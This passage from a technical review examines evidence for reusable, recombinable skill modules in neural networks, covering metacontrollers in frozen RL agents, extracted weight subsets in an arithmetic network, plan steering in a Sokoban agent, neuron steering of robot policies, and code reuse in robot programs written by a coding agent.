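During training, the encoder receives the whole recording, including the future, because an agent's goal often becomes clear only once the agent reaches it. The metacontroller learns to make the frozen network predict the recorded actions, with a penalty on the information in the proposed codes. This penalty favors keeping a code over repeatedly sending new ones. After training, the switch stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to near 1 when the agent changed subgoal, although the metacontroller was trained without subgoal labels. Its controllers lasted for whole subgoals, unlike the options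 in option-critic, which tend to shrink to a single step.

A policy facing a new task can't see the future, so the researchers replaced the encoder with a policy that chose codes and trained it by reinforcement learning. The agent received a reward only after completing the entire sequence. When the original network picked its own actions, it succeeded about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. The policy that chose codes reached a high success rate. A version that had to choose a new code at every step also succeeded fairly often at the start, but did not improve.

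The researchers also tested whether a code has the same effect in a new setting. They collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a given colour, then imposed them 30 steps into runs with different layouts. The ant reached the chosen colour in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without the intervention. For a change of colour absent from training, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes carry over, but not reliably, perhaps partly because the researchers got them by random sampling, which produces some poor codes.

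### Were the modules there before the controllers?

The network almost certainly had part of each skill before a controller was trained, though the training could have added the rest. The controller is a linear map that takes as input the network's activity at a single moment. Reaching a colour requires finding a way round randomly placed walls and, for the ant, coordinating eight joints, so the frozen layers must do most of the computation. Each grid controller also has only about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly three million in the network's layers.

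The controller might have created the connection between "go to this colour" and the mechanism for getting there. The probes are some evidence against this, because they detected the subgoal in the network's activity before any controller existed. Controllers also generally did better on the new task when the researchers inserted them into a network that had trained for longer. That difference must come from the original network, but longer training might have made the network better at moving around in general rather than made its subgoals clearer.

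Kobayashi and colleagues put more weight on a comparison in which the original network kept learning alongside the metacontroller. The metacontroller usually switched once, at the start, and reinforcement learning on the new task almost always failed. They conclude that the frozen network already contained a representation that matched the subgoals. This seems plausible, but the comparison mainly shows that freezing the network helps the metacontroller find the subgoals. If the network can change, it can learn to produce a whole route from one code, whatever it contained before. In the ant experiment, the network that kept learning started from the same pretrained weights as the frozen one.

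A further control would be to train the same controllers inside a network from an agent that moves just as well but heads for random, unmarked places. If those controllers could reach the colours in a new order equally well, the success of controllers in the original network should be attributed to the movement it had learned, not to subgoals. A frozen network with random weights, which Lepori and colleagues used to test their masks, would probably be too weak a control here, since a random network can't walk.

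None of these controls shows whether the network has one "go to blue" routine or several. The same matrix works at different points in a sequence, but it could be activating one of several copies of the routine, or all of them. To find out, researchers would have to damage the part of the network that responds to the controller and check whether the ant fails to reach blue in every task while still reaching the other colours.

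### Chaining parts of an arithmetic network

In the second recombination experiment, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) cut the parts out of a trained network and connected them by hand. For *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, they trained a feedforward network on pairs of seven-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$, to give the last seven bits of five answers at once, each in its own block of outputs: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$.

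They then set each of the network's 194,700 weights to zero in turn and measured how much each answer changed. For each answer, they kept roughly the most important quarter of the weights in every layer, leaving out any with almost no effect, and set the rest to zero. They call the surviving weights a functional token, which is unrelated to a language model's tokens. With only the token for one answer, the network kept much of its accuracy on that answer and did worse on the others.

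Shi and colleagues used these tokens to compute $a(a+b)$ in two ways, both without retraining. In the first, they passed $a$ and $b$ through the addition token, rounded its output to bits, and fed the result into the multiplication token together with $a$. For $a=3$ and $b=5$, the steps are $3+5=8$ and $8\times3=24$. In the second, they computed $a^2$ and $ab$ separately and added them, giving $9+15=24$. In networks trained with strong regularization, both methods were at least as accurate as the full network's answer for $a(a+b)$.

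Shi and colleagues scored each bit separately, which makes the accuracy sound more impressive than it is. In the worst case, the full network got 78% of the bits in $a(a+b)$ right. If errors in different bits were independent, it would get all seven right only about 18% of the time. Some bits are also easy to guess. The last bit of $a(a+b)$ is 1 only when $a$ is odd and $b$ is even, so always answering 0 is right three quarters of the time.

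A bigger problem with treating this as evidence of modules is that the complete network could be chained in the same way. One could run it once to get $a+b$, then feed that back in with $a$ to get the product. The network would have to be able to add and multiply, but it wouldn't need separate parts for doing so. Chaining also worked in networks trained without regularization, whose tokens were much larger. The experiment does show that the tokens still work on inputs that come from another token. But $a(a+b)$ was one of the trained tasks, and the experimenters, not the network, passed the numbers from one token to the next.

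One could test for reuse inside the network by deleting the weights that matter most for multiplication and checking whether the network's own answer for $a(a+b)$ also becomes wrong. Some of those weights may matter for both answers only because both require reading the inputs. The deletion would therefore have to leave addition intact, since addition needs the same inputs.

The effect of regularization is clearer. Shi and colleagues penalized the absolute size of the weights, which pushes a small weight towards zero as hard as a large one. Without the penalty, each token contained about a quarter of the weights, largely because the extraction rule kept a quarter. A weak penalty left the tokens about as large but made them more accurate. A stronger penalty made them much smaller with little loss of accuracy, and the smallest token for $a(a+b)$ kept only about 1% of the weights. Penalizing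 the square of each weight was less effective, because that penalty pushes less as a weight approaches zero.

The parts also became more specialized, mainly in the deeper layers. The specialization score runs from 0, where the important weights matter equally to all five answers, to 1, where each matters to only one. The median score for the last hidden layer rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer remained more widely shared. As in the networks of Qian and colleagues, the penalty encouraged separation, which is different from reuse.

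### Changing a Sokoban agent's plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and can't pull them back, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent agent trained on this game without a built-in model of how the maze works. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The decoded directions often formed complete routes, which the agent extended or revised before acting.

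To test whether the routes guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated it with random vectors of similar size.

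| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors often worked too. Almost any disturbance on the short route can apparently send the agent the other way, so the 56% success rate in the first layer is weaker evidence than it would seem alone. The random results also varied widely between sets of vectors. Even so, the gap over the random vectors in the third layer is large for both kinds of route, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probes decode.

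The agent also recombines pieces in a sense, since it builds routes for new mazes out of the same few directions. But this reuse is partly built in. The agent's network is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every square, and a vector that means "push right" on one square is likely to mean the same on another. All the levels also belong to one game, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would use its planning machinery in a different task.

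### Steering robot policies

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers build these policies from models already trained on text and images. Each neuron in a feedforward layer of such a model adds a fixed vector to the network's activity, which makes some words more likely as output. The researchers chose small groups of neurons whose vectors promoted words related to "slow", "fast", "low" or "high", and held those neurons at a fixed level while the policy ran.

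In simulation, steering with the "fast" neurons produced movements about 28% larger on average than steering with the "slow" ones across ten tasks. The researchers also tested a physical arm whose policy they had trained on unlabeled demonstrations that varied in height or speed. Steering with the "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and steering with the "slow" neurons gave the smallest movements per step, but the "high" and "fast" neurons did about the same as no intervention. Random neurons also had little effect, and adding the matching word to the written instruction had less effect than steering. In the speed test, the arm carried out the unsteered movements while the researchers recorded what the steered policy would have done, so they didn't measure how steering would affect a complete task.

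Neurons associated with the word "slow" can slow a robot arm, which is surprising because training as a robot controller gave the policy no information about what its action codes meant. But steering doesn't establish reuse, even when it works in many tasks, because it shows what a part can make the network do when forced, not what the part does when nobody interferes. For example, if a researcher activates a point downstream of both of agent B's routines, such as the cable to the gripper's motor, the gripper will close in both tasks, just as in agent A.

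Steering can look most successful where there is no flexible skill. For example, the injected activity that made π0.5 repeat recorded movements also sent the gripper to where the object had been before it was moved. Häon and colleagues add that a vector's meaning can change between models, tasks and moments, so a group of neurons that slows the arm while it carries a toy might do something else while it opens a drawer.

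To test for reuse, one could start with two tasks in which the policy slows down by itself, such as lowering a full cup and inserting a plug. If silencing the "slow" neurons made the arm move too fast in both tasks without worsening its aim or grip, the tasks would probably share a mechanism for slowing down.

### Skills written as code

When skills are written as computer code, anyone can read them and count how often they recur. In *ReSkill*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write and revise programs for a two-armed robot. Each program combines functions for steps such as locating an object, planning a path, grasping, and checking the result. The finished programs run without the coding agent. They averaged 83.6% success on ten simulated tasks, although that average includes some of the trials used to choose between versions.

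To measure reuse, Sun and colleagues compared the structure of the functions in each task's own code. They counted a function as a verbatim match if another task had a function with the same name and identical code. Of the 611 functions in the ten tasks, 19% had such a match. Of the 345 functions in four tasks added later, 39% did, ranging from 33% to 47% per task. Several functions often reappeared together. For example, the functions for planning grasps and calculating joint angles in the object-sorting program were also in the programs for packing a box and storing a laptop.

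These percentages have a clear meaning, unlike the overlap between two circuits, but they compare the code's text rather than what it does. Code that does the same job in a different way may not count as a match, and functions with identical text can behave differently if they call other functions that differ. The count also covers only task-specific code and leaves out the shared library, so it misses some of the clearest reuse, where several programs directly call the same library functions.

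The functions match because the coding agent copied a working function from one program into another, which is transfer without reuse. Correcting one copy doesn't change the others, whereas correcting a function in the shared library can help every program that calls it.

Even so, the programs are modular. The coding agent once replaced the method for calculating joint angles; the old method had sometimes swung an arm backwards. Planning time fell from several hundred seconds to between 1 and 15 seconds, with no change to the order of steps or the other skills.

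Recombination has limits even when the parts are this easy to copy between tasks. Storing a laptop required fitting it into a slot only about 3 mm wider than the laptop. No earlier task had needed that precision, so the coding agent had no suitable skill to copy and went a long time without a complete success.
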